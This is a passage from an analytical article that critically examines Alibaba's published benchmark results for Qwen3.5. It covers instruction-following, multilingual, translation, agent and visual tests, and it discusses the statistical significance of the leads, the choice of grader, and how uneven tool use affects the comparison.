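This kind of training can make answers worse. In one of Pyatkin and colleagues' examples, the prompt asks how far a flower shop should cut its prices to maximise profit. It also requires at least 972 words, five uses of the word "interview" and several other keywords. The trained model repeated the keywords in bold throughout its answer instead of solving the problem. On AlpacaEval 2, which rates general chat answers, Tülu 3's score fell from 33.5 to 21.3.

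The researchers then tried to correct this by adding a second reward. An answer that satisfied the constraint earned extra credit if a separate model also rated it as a good reply, and lost half a point if not. AlpacaEval recovered to 31.6, but IFBench dropped to about 30, losing most of its earlier gain.

Alibaba Cloud credits Qwen3.5's progress to reinforcement learning on "virtually all RL tasks and environments we could conceive". It says it worked to make the tasks harder and more general, and did not optimise for specific metrics. Even if this is true, Alibaba may well have trained on checkable constraints. A developer using every task it can think of would be unlikely to leave out one so easy to grade. Pyatkin and colleagues had released their training constraints and checking programs seven months earlier, and IFBench's own 58 constraints have been public for just as long. Alibaba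 has not published enough about its training to show whether it used them.

Outside testing confirms that the improvement is real. In Artificial Analysis' tests, Qwen3.5 scored 28 points higher on IFBench than Qwen3-235B, Alibaba's previous large open-weight model, and 12 points higher on Humanity's Last Exam. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* states that the company runs each of 294 IFBench prompts five times and tests all models under the same conditions. Alibaba therefore cannot have produced the gain through favourable test settings. But targeted training on constraints would also produce a jump this large.

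### MultiChallenge

MultiChallenge is harder to train for in this way, because no simple program can grade it. Sirdeshmukh, Deshpande and colleagues (2025) built it at the data company Scale AI from 273 conversations of up to ten turns. The tested model writes only the last reply. In one conversation, a user organising a children's film festival begins by ruling out films rated 15 or 18 in the UK. The user later asks for historical films without repeating the rule, and the model fails if it suggests one with either rating.

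Only 69 of the conversations test standing instructions like this one. Another 113 test whether the model remembers facts about the user. In one, the user mentions a girlfriend's nut allergy while looking for a restaurant and later asks for dessert recipes. A further 41 involve editing a text or plan through several versions, and 50 test whether the model sticks to what it said earlier when the user wrongly contradicts it. Alibaba published only the total score, so Qwen3.5's lead could come mainly from remembering facts.

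An AI model grades the replies. When Sirdeshmukh and colleagues gave the grader the whole conversation and asked for a verdict, it agreed with human raters only 37 percent of the time. They then had people write one yes-or-no question for each conversation, such as whether any of the suggested desserts contains nuts. The grader now sees only that question and the final reply, which raised agreement to 94 percent.

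The benchmark's score is the plain average of the four category scores, so a conversation in a small category counts for more. If Qwen3.5 did equally well in every category, its standard error is

¼ √( 0.676 × 0.324 × (1/113 + 1/69 + 1/41 + 1/50) )

or 3.0 points. A lead over a model with a similar score would have to be about 8.5 points to count. The 3.4-point lead over Gemini is far below that. The 9.7-point lead over GPT-5.2 is just large enough, and the 13.4-point lead over Claude is clearly large enough.

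However, the 57.9 that Alibaba reports for GPT-5.2 looks suspiciously low. Scale Labs' public *MultiChallenge* leaderboard does not include GPT-5.2 or Qwen3.5, but it lists the older GPT-5.1 at 63.4 with thinking on, more than five points higher. OpenAI's newer model may have gotten worse, but a lower effort setting or a different grader could also explain the gap.

| Model | Alibaba's table | Public leaderboard |
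|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 64.2 | 65.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 54.2 | 59.0 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 62.7 | 61.4 |

Against the leaderboard's scores, Qwen3.5's 67.6 would still rank first among these models, but its lead would shrink to 1.9 points over Gemini and 8.6 over Claude. The two sets of scores may not be comparable, though. On 3 February 2026, 13 days before Alibaba's release, Scale switched to Gemini 2.5 Pro as the grader and revised 54 of the tasks. *MultiChallenge Update* (Gupta and Siegel, 2026) explains that some questions had been ambiguous and that the new grader agrees with human raters more often. Alibaba does not say which version or grader it used.

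The choice of grader can change a model's score by as much as the gaps between the models. Xu and colleagues had three AI judges grade the same replies to their open-ended tasks, and a model's score varied by up to 8.7 points depending on the judge, but the ranking of the models hardly changed. If Alibaba used one grader for all four models, its ranking is therefore more reliable than the scores themselves.

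MultiChallenge may also slightly favour Qwen3.5. It includes only conversations in which at least three of six chosen models failed. Those six included earlier models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, but none from Alibaba. Sirdeshmukh and colleagues acknowledge that this selection biases the test against those six models. Their successors may share some of the same weaknesses, which would make the test a little harder for the three US models than for Qwen3.5.

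Despite these problems, MultiChallenge gives some support to Alibaba's account of broad training. Qwen3-235B scores 41.2 on the leaderboard, about 26 points below Alibaba's score for Qwen3.5, and the improvement on IFBench is about as large. Training on word counts and keywords alone would probably not produce that gain on MultiChallenge. However, Scale has not tested Qwen3.5, and a developer can also use an AI grader during training to reward the kind of replies that score well on MultiChallenge.

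### Newer tests

Neither of two newer tests of instruction following directly checks Alibaba's results. COMPLEXIF, Xu and colleagues' benchmark, includes four smaller Qwen3.5 models but not the 397-billion-parameter model, and it replaces the Claude and Gemini models in Alibaba's table with newer ones. The best model tested, Gemini 3.1 Pro, satisfied every constraint in only 48.4 percent of the checkable tasks. The main difficulty was the number of constraints. On average, models solved 33 percent of tasks with one constraint and 13 percent of tasks with three. Most IFEval and IFBench prompts contain only one or two, so a high score on those tests does not mean a model can handle a long list of requirements.

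*SEQUOR* (Canaverde, Alves and colleagues, 2026) tested much longer conversations of 50 turns each. It took its constraints from real chats, where users had asked for things like snarky answers or no pronouns. It evaluated ten open-weight models and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, but none of the four models compared here. GPT-5.2 only wrote sample answers for checking the graders. When users set a single rule at the start, the average model's accuracy fell by 26 percent between the first turn and the last. When they added rules along the way, it fell by 63 percent.

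By contrast, Xu and colleagues found no decline between four and ten turns, and Sirdeshmukh and colleagues found no clear effect of length in MultiChallenge. Forgetting seems to become serious only in longer conversations than these. Qwen3.5's 67.6 on MultiChallenge is therefore weak evidence of whether it would still follow a user's rule after 50 turns.

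## Multilingual tests: first on one of eight

Eight benchmarks in Alibaba's table test the models in languages other than English. Qwen3.5 scores highest of the four models on one of them, and Gemini 3 Pro scores highest on six.

| Test | Task | GPT-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Gemini 3 Pro | Qwen3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMMLU | translated exam questions | 89.5 | 90.1 | 90.6 | 88.5 |
| MMLU-ProX | harder translated exam questions | 83.7 | 85.7 | 87.7 | 84.7 |
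| INCLUDE | native questions on regional knowledge | 87.5 | 86.2 | 90.5 | 85.6 |
| NOVA-63 | native questions from 63 disciplines | 54.6 | 56.7 | 56.7 | 59.1 |
| Global PIQA | physical common sense | 90.9 | 91.6 | 93.2 | 89.8 |
| PolyMATH | mathematics | 62.5 | 79.0 | 81.6 | 73.3 |
| WMT24++ | translation | 78.8 | 79.7 | 80.7 | 78.9 |
| MAXIFE | instruction following | 88.4 | 79.2 | 87.5 | 88.2 |

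### What the tests measure

Four of the eight tests are knowledge exams. MMMLU is a translation of the English exam MMLU, and MMLU-ProX is a translation of MMLU's harder successor, MMLU-Pro. *Muse Glimmer 30B* (2026), a technical report on another model tested on MMLU-ProX, reports that the test has almost 12,000 questions per language. Language models translated the questions, and experts then checked them. Alibaba gives the average MMLU-ProX score over 29 languages.

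INCLUDE and NOVA-63 use questions that people originally wrote in each language. This avoids the stilted wording of translated questions and allows for local subjects, such as a country's driving rules. Global PIQA tests physical common sense, such as how to do a household task. PolyMATH uses mathematics problems originally written in English.

MAXIFE extends IFEval's kind of test to other languages. *MaXIFE* (Liu, Ma and colleagues, 2025) describes 1,667 tasks in 23 languages. Programs check some of the instructions, and an AI model checks others.

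WMT24++ is the only one of the eight that tests translation. Alibaba Cloud used a harder subset and graded the translations with XCOMET-XXL, a model trained to predict how people would rate a translation. Burkert, Peljak-Łapińska and Zelený (2026) note in *M-GATE* that such models match human judgment imperfectly, particularly for very good translations and for languages with little training data. All six models in Alibaba's table score between 77.6 and 80.7 on WMT24++, so a modest grading error could change their order.

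### The caption in The Decoder

The Decoder's claim that Qwen3.5 posts top scores in multilingualism is wrong if the comparison includes the US models. Qwen3.5 is first on NOVA-63, second on MAXIFE, third on MMLU-ProX, PolyMATH and WMT24++, and last on MMMLU, INCLUDE and Global PIQA. It beats GPT-5.2 on four of the eight tests, and Claude and Gemini on two each.

Two of the four wins over GPT-5.2 are also weak evidence of an advantage. Qwen3.5 leads by only 0.1 points on WMT24++. It leads by 10.8 points on PolyMATH, but GPT-5.2's score there is oddly low, probably because of its settings or the grading rather than its mathematical ability. Kimi K2.5's PolyMATH score of 43.1 also looks wrong, because it is 30 points below Qwen3.5's even though Kimi K2.5 beats Qwen3.5 on AIME 2026.

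The one-point lead on MMLU-ProX is only slightly more solid. The test uses the same questions in all 29 languages, so it does not provide 29 times as much independent evidence. With 12,000 questions, a lead would need to be about 0.9 points to stand out from chance. On MAXIFE, the standard error is about 0.8 points, so GPT-5.2, Qwen3.5 and Gemini are effectively level and Claude is clearly behind.

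Readers would probably take "top scores" in the caption to mean first place, because the caption uses the same phrase for instruction following, where Qwen3.5 is first on two of three tests. The caption is correct if Qwen3.5 is compared only with the two other Chinese models in the table, Qwen3-Max-Thinking and Kimi K2.5, which it beats on all eight tests by half a point to 30 points. It would also be correct if "top scores" meant high scores, since Qwen3.5 is within five points of the leader on every test except PolyMATH.

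### The one first place

NOVA-63, the test that Qwen3.5 wins, comes largely from Alibaba. *NOVA-63* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) has nine authors. Six worked at the company, including the Qwen researcher Junyang Lin, and the others were at Peking University and Zhejiang University. The test has 93,536 questions from native speakers of 14 languages, and Zhang and colleagues presented it as a remedy for translated, poorly balanced exams.

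Qwen3.5's 2.4-point lead over Claude and Gemini on NOVA-63 is probably not due to chance. A lead of that size would be statistically significant with about 3,300 questions, and NOVA-63 has 28 times as many, though Alibaba does not say whether it used all of them.

There is no sign that the test favours Alibaba's models in general. Qwen3-Max-Thinking, the company's older flagship, scores 54.2 on it, the lowest of the six models. NOVA-63 and PolyMATH share three Alibaba authors, including Lin, yet Qwen3.5 is eight points behind Gemini on PolyMATH. Still, a developer that owns a test can use it throughout a model's development to decide which training methods to keep, which can raise the score even if none of the questions enter the training data.

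It is also unclear which version of the test Alibaba used. In a separate table for the base model, the network before its later stages of training, Alibaba Cloud lists a score of 67.55 on a test called "Nova", more than eight points above the finished model's 59.1 on NOVA-63. The later training raised the scores on MMMLU and INCLUDE by 2.7 and 6.3 points, so a large drop on NOVA-63 would be strange. The two tables probably use different selections of questions or scoring rules, but Alibaba does not explain the discrepancy.

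### Knowledge or language skill

A model can fail a chemistry question in Turkish because it doesn't understand Turkish or because it doesn't know the chemistry. Skorobogat, Prabhu and Bethge (2026) argue in *Round-Trip Translation Reveals What Frontier Multilingual Benchmarks Miss* that today's best models usually fail such questions because they don't know the subject. If so, multilingual exams mostly measure the same abilities as English ones.

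The researchers, at the Tübingen AI Center in Germany, tested three open-weight models: Kimi K2, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp and Qwen3-235B. They ran each with and without thinking, which gave six configurations to rank. The two multilingual tests were INCLUDE and MT-AIME24, a translated mathematics contest. The researchers compared the rankings on these tests with rankings on similar English tests and on LMArena, a website where users vote for the better of two models' answers.

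Their measure was Spearman's rank correlation,

ρ = 1 − 6 Σ*d*² / ( *n*(*n*² − 1) )

where *n* is the number of configurations and *d* is the difference between a configuration's two ranks. The value runs from 1 for identical rankings to −1 for reversed ones.

| Multilingual test | Correlation with a similar English test | Correlation with LMArena ratings |
|---|---|---|
| MT-AIME24 | 0.94 (AIME 2025) | −0.09 |
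| INCLUDE | 0.83 (MMLU-Pro) | −0.26 |

With six configurations, the denominator is 6 × 35 = 210, so a correlation of 0.94 means the rankings differ only by a swap of two neighbours. Six of the 720 possible orderings match at least this closely, so chance would produce such a result less than 1 percent of the time. The correlations with LMArena are much less informative, because a value of −0.26 from six configurations is compatible with no relationship, or even with a fairly strong positive one.

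The six configurations are also only three models, each counted twice. Thinking raised MT-AIME24 scores by more than 20 points but had little effect on LMArena ratings, and this difference alone could explain much of the pattern. Skorobogat and colleagues accept that the correlations aren't enough to support the argument on their own. LMArena is also an imperfect measure, because users may vote for an answer's style or content rather than its command of the language.

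The best additional evidence comes from the errors Qwen3-235B made in 11 languages with thinking on, which the researchers sorted by cause. On MT-AIME24, every error in French, Russian and Thai was a failure of reasoning rather than a misunderstanding of the question. On INCLUDE, more than 96 percent of the errors in Bengali and Chinese were gaps in knowledge. Most of the models they examined reasoned in English whatever the language of the question, but on INCLUDE, Qwen3-235B reasoned in the language of the question.

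Of Alibaba's eight multilingual tests, the study ran only INCLUDE, but Alibaba's own table allows a similar check with six different models. The correlation between INCLUDE and the English test MMLU-Pro is again 0.83. MMLU-Pro's correlation is 0.94 with MMMLU and exactly 1 with MMLU-ProX, where the six models rank in the same order as on MMLU-Pro.

This is weaker support for the argument than it appears, because WMT24++ scores have a 0.99 correlation with MMLU-Pro even though translation requires little recall of academic facts. The models in Alibaba's table may differ in overall strength, with the better ones doing better at everything. Skorobogat and colleagues chose three models of similar strength to reduce this problem, but that is a very small sample.

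Comparing each model's scores on MMLU-Pro and its multilingual version, MMLU-ProX, separates language from knowledge more directly. Qwen3.5 scores 3.1 points lower on MMLU-ProX than on MMLU-Pro. The drop is 3.7 points for GPT-5.2, 3.8 for Claude, 2.1 for Gemini and 7.2 for Qwen3-Max-Thinking. The comparison is rough because the two tests' questions are not quite identical, but it suggests that Qwen3.5 handles the change of language about as well as GPT-5.2 and Claude do, and much better than Alibaba's older Qwen3-Max-Thinking does.

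Alibaba researchers surveyed 2,024 non-English benchmark datasets and reported "a mismatch between academic benchmarks and real-world applications", according to Slator's *What AI Translation Can Do to Improve Multilingual LLM Evaluation*.

### Round-trip translation

Skorobogat and colleagues propose a different kind of test, in which a model translates an English text into other languages and back. A judge compares the result with the original. Both are in English, so the judge does not need to know the other languages, and nobody has to write a reference translation.

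The Lost in Translation benchmark uses 200 texts, including scientific abstracts, passages with implied meanings and slang. Each text goes through eight chains of four languages. In the African chain, the model translates from English into Swahili, then into Arabic, Hausa, Amharic and back into English. An AI model, Grok 4.1 Fast, lists the errors and deducts 1 point for each minor error, 5 for each major one and 25 for each critical one. A text passes if it scores at least 80.

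This test included Qwen3.5 but not GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 or Gemini 3 Pro. The only Gemini model in the study is Gemini 3 Flash, which is smaller and cheaper than Gemini 3 Pro and ran without thinking. The table compares it with Qwen3.5 in thinking mode. The first pair of columns gives the percentage of texts that passed, the study's main measure. The second pair gives a separate overall rating from 0 to 100 by the same judge.

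| Language chains | Passed: Qwen3.5 | Passed: Gemini 3 Flash | Rating: Qwen3.5 | Rating: Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-resource | 89.5 | 97.0 | 90.8 | 93.0 |
| Medium-resource | 82.0 | 94.7 | 87.8 | 91.6 |
| Low-resource | 28.0 | 59.2 | 64.4 | 79.4 |

A high-resource language is one with plenty of text for training, such as Japanese or German. On these chains, Qwen3.5 is 2.2 points behind Gemini 3 Flash by rating. On the low-resource chains, the gap is 15 points by rating and 31 by texts passed. Qwen3.5's rating there is 64.4, and nearly three-quarters of its texts failed.

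Qwen3.5 does especially badly on the South American chain, which includes Quechua and Guarani. Only 15 percent of its texts passed there, against 41 percent on the African chain. It also does poorly on informal English, with a pass rate of 45.0 percent against 80.3 percent for Gemini 3 Flash. Its best category is scientific abstracts, where it passes 88.1 percent of the time against Gemini's 85.6 percent, though the difference is within the margin of error.

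Qwen3.5 ranks second among the open-weight models in the study. Its average pass rate over the eight chains is 71.3 percent, just behind the 71.9 percent of Google's Gemma 4 31B. Qwen3-235B scored 53.2 percent with thinking on, and only 1.2 percent on the low-resource chains, so Alibaba has made real progress on low-resource languages.

The test is deliberately harsh, because errors build up along a chain. A model that handles Spanish well but Quechua badly fails the whole text, and the score does not show which language caused the failure. A round trip can also hide mistakes, because a clumsy sentence in Hausa might turn back into good English. To check for this, Skorobogat and colleagues wrote another 60 passages full of idioms, ambiguous words and misleading grammar. Qwen3.5 came second on these, with 63.5 percent against 71.0 for Gemini 3 Flash, and the ranking of the models barely changed.

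The results suggest that Qwen3.5 could have large weaknesses in some languages that aren't visible in Alibaba's average WMT24++ score. Qwen3.5 trails Gemini 3 Pro by an average of 1.8 points across 55 languages. The average gap would be the same if Qwen3.5 trailed by 20 points in five languages and tied in the other 50.

M-GATE, a benchmark by Burkert and colleagues at the translation company RWS, also uses round trips but goes through one language at a time. The only Alibaba models among the 53 it covers are Qwen3-235B, Qwen3.6 Max and Qwen3.7 Max. Because Qwen3.5 is not included, the results can't be used to check Alibaba's table directly.

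M-GATE helps with one weakness of the Tübingen study, its reliance on a single AI judge. Burkert and colleagues used three and had professional linguists rate 300 of the same round trips. The judges' average rating correlated at 0.78 with the linguists' average, and the correlation was about as high for rare languages as for common ones.

The benchmark also has a grammar test, in which a model must decide whether a sentence is correct. One Finnish example uses "Thaimaaseen" for "to Thailand" instead of the correct "Thaimaahan". Most models did little better than guessing, including some that translate well. Linguists had picked the sentences because they fooled other models, so the scores are weak evidence of how well models catch ordinary mistakes.

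### Agent tasks in eleven languages

None of Alibaba's eight multilingual rows tests a model as an agent. *OMNILINGUALGAIA2* (Caciolai, Huguet Cabot and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Meta, tests models as agents on a simulated phone that contains a user's emails, calendar and other apps. The model has to find information or carry out a request, and the grader checks its actions and its reply. The researchers translated the requests and the phone's contents from English into ten languages.

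Qwen3.5 attempted 640 tasks in each language. The table gives the percentage it completed on a single attempt.

| Language | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| English | 31.6 |
| Italian | 23.9 |
| Spanish | 23.1 |
| Portuguese | 23.0 |
| French | 22.5 |
| Indonesian | 21.6 |
| German | 21.1 |
| Turkish | 17.7 |
| Chinese | 16.2 |
| Japanese | 10.0 |
| Hindi | 9.2 |

Qwen3.5 completed less than a third as many tasks in Hindi and Japanese as in English, though neither language is rare. It completed only half as many in Chinese as in English, which is more surprising because Alibaba is a Chinese company and says it enriched the model's training data in Chinese.

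Part of the loss comes from the translated tasks rather than the model. In one task, the user asks for calendar events whose titles begin with "Research", but the Spanish, Chinese and Japanese versions used words for job titles, so the agent looked for the wrong thing. Caciolai and colleagues analysed the failures of Claude Opus 4.7, a newer Anthropic model, and attributed 55 percent of its gap between English and the other languages to the model, 35 percent to faulty translation and 10 percent to grading errors. They did not repeat the analysis for Qwen3.5, whose breakdown could be different.

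The scores above come from a setting with low thinking effort, and a second run at high effort gave about the same results. Across the four Qwen3.5 models tested, the gap between English and the average of the other languages grew from 8.1 points for the smallest to 12.7 for the 397-billion-parameter model, partly because the larger model does so much better in English. Its average in the other languages is about 60 percent of its English score, slightly better than the smallest model's 55 percent.

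The study included newer models from the three US companies instead of the ones in Alibaba's table. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 kept roughly 80 percent of their English success rate in other languages. Qwen3.5 seems to lose considerably more, though the rules for counting failed runs may have differed slightly. It loses only three or four points on translated exams. Unlike a multiple-choice exam, an agent's work requires understanding an ambiguous request, matching names across several apps and writing a suitable reply.

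### What support for 201 languages means

Alibaba says Qwen3.5 supports 201 languages and dialects, up from 119 for the previous generation. The Decoder repeated both numbers, but neither source defines how well the model must handle a language for it to count as supported. A model can learn to produce sentences in a language from fairly little text, and a company could reasonably call that support even if the model can't translate a contract or explain a medicine's side effects in that language.

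Translation quality depends heavily on how much text a language has online. Burkert and colleagues compared average translation scores in 29 languages with each language's share of Common Crawl, a public collection of web pages that many developers use for training. The correlation was 0.86, with the shares on a logarithmic scale. On a scale from 0 to 1, models averaged 0.88 for German and 0.29 for Fijian. There were exceptions, such as Maltese, which scored 0.74 despite its tiny share of the web. Maltese is an official EU language, so it has many professional translations.

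Most languages beyond the first few dozen have little text online, so the 82 that Alibaba added are likely to be among those the model handles less well. *MMLU-ProX* (Xuan, 2025) also reports that exam scores drop markedly in low-resource languages, especially African ones. Alibaba published only an average for the 29 languages in that test, though it must have separate results for each.

Alibaba also enlarged the model's vocabulary, the list of tokens it can read and write, from 150,000 to 250,000. It says this makes encoding and decoding 10 to 60 percent more efficient in most languages. The same text needs fewer tokens, so it takes less computation to process and leaves more room in the context window. This helps speakers of languages whose text other models split into many small pieces, but it does not make the answers more accurate.

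Testing nearly all 201 languages would be feasible. According to *Omnilingual MT* (2026), a study of machine translation, one public translation test covers 213 language varieties and another covers 275. Alibaba's release post doesn't list scores by language for either test, which would let speakers of Amharic or Quechua see how well Qwen3.5 handles their own language.

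## Visual tasks: where Qwen3.5 leads and under what conditions

Qwen3.5 leads far more often on tests with images than on text-only tests. Of its 22 first places in Alibaba's table, 17 are in the vision half, and nine of those are in visual mathematics, puzzles and text recognition. Some of these leads are solid, others amount to one or two questions, and one exists only because Alibaba gave its model a tool that the US models did not have.

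### Mathematics and puzzles

| Test | Task | GPT-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Gemini 3 Pro | Qwen3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MathVision | competition problems with diagrams | 83.0 | 74.3 | 86.6 | 88.6 |
| MathVista (mini) | graphs, charts and geometry | 83.1 | 80.0 | 87.9 | 90.3 |
| We-Math | school mathematics with figures | 79.0 | 70.0 | 86.9 | 87.9 |
| DynaMath | problems in several variants | 86.8 | 79.7 | 85.1 | 86.3 |
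| ZEROBench | very hard questions about photographs | 9 | 3 | 10 | 12 |
| ZEROBench subquestions | single steps of those questions | 33.2 | 28.4 | 39.0 | 41.0 |
| BabyVision | children's picture puzzles | 34.4 | 14.2 | 49.7 | 52.3 |
| MMMU | college-level questions with images | 86.7 | 80.7 | 87.2 | 85.0 |
| MMMU-Pro | harder version of MMMU | 79.5 | 70.6 | 81.0 | 79.0 |

MathVision has 3,040 problems from mathematics competitions. Qwen's model card includes a sample question that appears to be one of them. Four circles are centred on the corners of a square. The two big circles touch each other and both small ones, and the task is to find the ratio of the big radius to the small one. If the square's side is 1, its diagonal is √2. The big circles meet at the middle of the diagonal, so their radius is √2/2. A big and a small circle meet along each side, so the small radius is 1 − √2/2. The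 ratio is 1 + √2, or about 2.41. Two of the wrong choices, 2.5 and 0.8π, are too close to this to rule out by eye, so the model has to calculate the answer.

Qwen3.5's two-point lead over Gemini on MathVision is probably real, because the benchmark has enough problems that a gap of about 1.7 points or more is unlikely to be due to chance.

The lead on MathVista is less certain. This test uses many kinds of figures. For example, a question might show the graph of a function and ask whether it is steeper at one point than at another. Alibaba used the short, 1,000-question version, on which a lead of less than about 2.7 points could be due to chance, and Qwen3.5 leads Gemini by 2.4. Moonshot ran Gemini on the same questions for its *Kimi K2.5* report and measured 89.8, compared with Alibaba's 87.9. Moonshot's figure would reduce Qwen3.5's lead to half a point. On the two other mathematics tests,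 Qwen3.5 leads Gemini by one point on We-Math and trails GPT-5.2 by half a point on DynaMath.

ZEROBench has only 100 questions, so Qwen3.5's lead over Gemini is two questions. In one example on the test's website, ZeroBench, the model has to work out the cost of ordering one of everything from a photograph of a menu in Hong Kong, which means finding every item and reading every price from an awkward angle. The makers selected the questions so that models would fail them, and when they released the test in 2025, none of the 20 models they tried answered any question correctly on the first attempt.

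Scores this low also depend heavily on luck. *ZeroBench* reports that in a year of tests on newer models, the best result was 19 questions right at least once in five attempts, but only 6 right in all five. Alibaba does not say how many attempts its score of 12 is based on. Under the usual formula, a lead on ZEROBench would have to be almost nine points to be distinguishable from luck, and only Qwen3.5's lead over Claude is that large.

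The 334 subquestions are easier and give a better comparison. Those about the menu include how many items it lists and what item 23 costs. Qwen3.5 got about seven more subquestions right than Gemini, which is also too few to matter. It got about 26 more right than GPT-5.2, which is barely enough to matter, and only if we ignore that several subquestions are about the same picture.

*BabyVision* (Chen, Xie and colleagues, 2026) tests skills that people have before they can read. It contains 388 puzzles of 22 types, based on visual development tests and textbooks for children under 12. In one puzzle, tangled lines connect a plastic cup, an old newspaper and an apple core to three coloured bins, and the model has to say which item goes into which bin. Gemini followed the wrong line where the lines cross and swapped the bins for the cup and the apple core.

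Sixteen adults averaged 94.1 percent on the full test, while Gemini, the best model in the study, scored 49.7. On a short version with 20 puzzles, Gemini scored above the average three-year-old but about 20 points below six-year-olds. Alibaba's 52.3 for Qwen3.5 would be a new high for a model, though still far below the adult average. But that score comes from a different kind of test run.

### Reading an image with code

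Before a language model can work with an image, a vision encoder converts it into a limited number of tokens, which can lose small details. The model then tends to reason about the picture in words, which works poorly for shapes. Chen and colleagues found that models describe a winding line as a series of turns and lose track of it at crossings, while people follow it with their eyes.

A code interpreter helps with both problems. The model can write a short program that crops and enlarges part of the image, then look at the result. It can also leave the measuring to the program. Moonshot published examples from its own model, Kimi K2.5. To solve a maze, the model converted the picture to black and white and ran a breadth-first search. This method marks every point one step from the start, then every point two steps away, and so on, so the first route it finds to the exit is the shortest.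 For a pie chart, the model separated the slices by colour and calculated their areas from the pixels. For a spot-the-difference puzzle, it compared the two pictures pixel by pixel.

The Decoder describes an Alibaba demonstration in which Qwen3.5 also writes Python code to solve a maze. Mazes, one of the puzzle types in BabyVision, are hard for models to solve without code. In Chen and colleagues' test, Gemini solved 30 percent of them, while adults solved 95 percent.

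Alibaba Cloud used the code interpreter for two rows of the vision table, BabyVision and V\*. It disclosed this in a note and also gave the scores without the tool.

| Test | Qwen3.5 with code | Qwen3.5 without code | Gemini 3 Pro | Lead with code | Lead without code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BabyVision | 52.3 | 43.3 | 49.7 | 2.6 | −6.4 |
| V\* | 95.8 | 91.1 | 88.0 | 7.8 | 3.1 |

On BabyVision, the tool decides who is first. Without it, Qwen3.5 is second, well behind Gemini and well ahead of GPT-5.2.

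The US models almost certainly had no such tool on BabyVision. Their scores in Alibaba's table are the same as those reported by Chen and colleagues, who ran the models through the companies' standard interfaces at maximum reasoning effort and mention no tools. All three scores are averages of three runs.

The rivals could have had the same help. Google DeepMind reports some of Gemini 3 Pro's results with code execution, and OpenAI recommends turning on Python for visual tasks. With Python, GPT-5.2's score rises from 82.1 to 88.7 on the chart test CharXiv, but by less than a point on MMMU-Pro. The effect can be much larger. On the screenshot test ScreenSpot Pro, Google lists OpenAI's older GPT-5.1 at 3.5 percent, while OpenAI reports 64.2 percent for the same model with Python.

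In Moonshot's ZEROBench results, the benefit of tools varies by model. With tools, Claude rose from 3 questions correct to 9 and Gemini from 8 to 12, but GPT-5.2 fell from 9 to 7. Gemini's 12 matches the score Alibaba reports for Qwen3.5, which apparently did not use tools. On BabyVision, a three-point gain from code would put Gemini back in first place.

The BabyVision lead would be doubtful even under equal conditions. It is 2.6 points, or about ten puzzles, and a lead on a test of this size would have to be about seven points to be distinguishable from chance. Gemini's score also varied between runs, with a standard deviation equal to the lead.

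V\* tests whether a model can find a small detail in a large photograph, such as the colour of something a distant person is carrying. Qwen3.5 answered 174 of the 191 questions correctly without code. When it could use code to crop and enlarge the image, it got 183, which cut its errors from 17 to 8. Gemini got 168. Qwen3.5's six-question lead without code could easily be chance. Its 15-question lead with code is clearly too large for that, but Alibaba does not mention a tool for the other models. Qwen3.5 is well ahead of GPT-5.2, which got 145 (75.9%), and Claude, which got 128 (67.0%), with or without code.

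Whether to use the score with code depends on what the reader wants to know. Alibaba's hosted Qwen3.5-Plus includes a code interpreter, and its users probably don't care how the model solves a maze. People who download the weights have to set up the tool first. For a researcher who wants to know how well the model sees, the score without code, 43.3, is more suitable because BabyVision is designed to measure perception, and a search program needs very little of it.

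### Prompts and failed answers

Alibaba also made an unusual choice on MathVision, this time in its rivals' favour. It tested Qwen3.5 with one fixed prompt that asks for the final answer in a box, a formatting command in mathematical writing. For each of the other models, it counted the better of two runs, one with that instruction and one without. Testers often ask for the box so that a grading program can find the answer in a long piece of reasoning. A model that forgets the box can lose the point for a correct answer, and some models do a little worse when they have to follow a format.

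Taking the better of two runs raises a score slightly even if the instruction makes no difference. If a model's score varies from run to run with standard deviation *σ* around an average *μ*, the expected value of the higher of two runs is

*μ* + *σ* / √π

On a test with 3,040 problems, *σ* is at most about 0.6 points for a model as good as Gemini, so the bonus is at most about 0.35 points. The rule therefore cannot have produced Qwen3.5's lead and may have made it slightly smaller. Alibaba may also have tried several prompts on its own model before settling on one.

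Other settings seem to matter more than the boxed-answer format. On MathVision, Moonshot measured Claude at 77.1, almost three points above the better of Alibaba's two runs, and Gemini at 86.1, half a point below Alibaba's better run. Both companies list GPT-5.2 at 83.0. Qwen3.5 scored higher than all of these figures.

GPT-5.2 has a separate disadvantage that Alibaba does not mention. When Moonshot ran it on visual tests, it returned nothing for about 10 percent of the questions, even after three retries. Moonshot counted these as wrong and warned that GPT-5.2's scores may be too low. Alibaba seems to have copied some of these scores, including those for OCRBench, SimpleVQA and ZEROBench, so the failures probably affect its table too.

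A rough correction is to divide GPT-5.2's score by 0.9, which assumes it would have done equally well on the missing questions. This raises its score from 80.7 to 89.7 on OCRBench, a test of reading text, and from 55.8 to 62.0 on SimpleVQA. Qwen3.5 still leads on both. The same correction would give GPT-5.2 an implausible 96 on MMMU, so the failures cannot have been spread evenly, and the true effect on any one test is unknown. Even so, some of Qwen3.5's large margins on visual tests probably reflect an unreliable connection to GPT-5.2 as well as GPT-5.2's weaker vision.

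Qwen3.5 stays first on MathVision, MathVista, ZEROBench, OmniDocBench and OCRBench if Moonshot's figures for the US models replace Alibaba's. It also stays first on BabyVision if it can use its code interpreter.

### Questions that need expert knowledge

Gemini and GPT-5.2 lead on MMMU and MMMU-Pro, which, unlike the puzzles, require a lot of knowledge. MMMU has 11,500 college-level questions in 30 disciplines, and developers normally report the score on a subset of 900. A question might show a microscope image or a circuit diagram and test the relevant biology or physics. The Decoder correctly reported that Qwen3.5 trails both models on these benchmarks.

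Qwen3.5 trails Gemini by small margins, 2.2 points on MMMU and 2.0 on MMMU-Pro. The MMMU gap is below the approximately 3.2 points needed to establish a difference. The true gap on MMMU could be larger, since Chen and colleagues report a score of 92.8 for Gemini, more than five points above Alibaba's figure.

Models can answer some MMMU questions without the images. Chen and colleagues cite earlier research in which a model scored 42.9 percent with no images. MMMU-Pro excludes questions that models could answer from the text alone, but the remaining ones still require expert knowledge.

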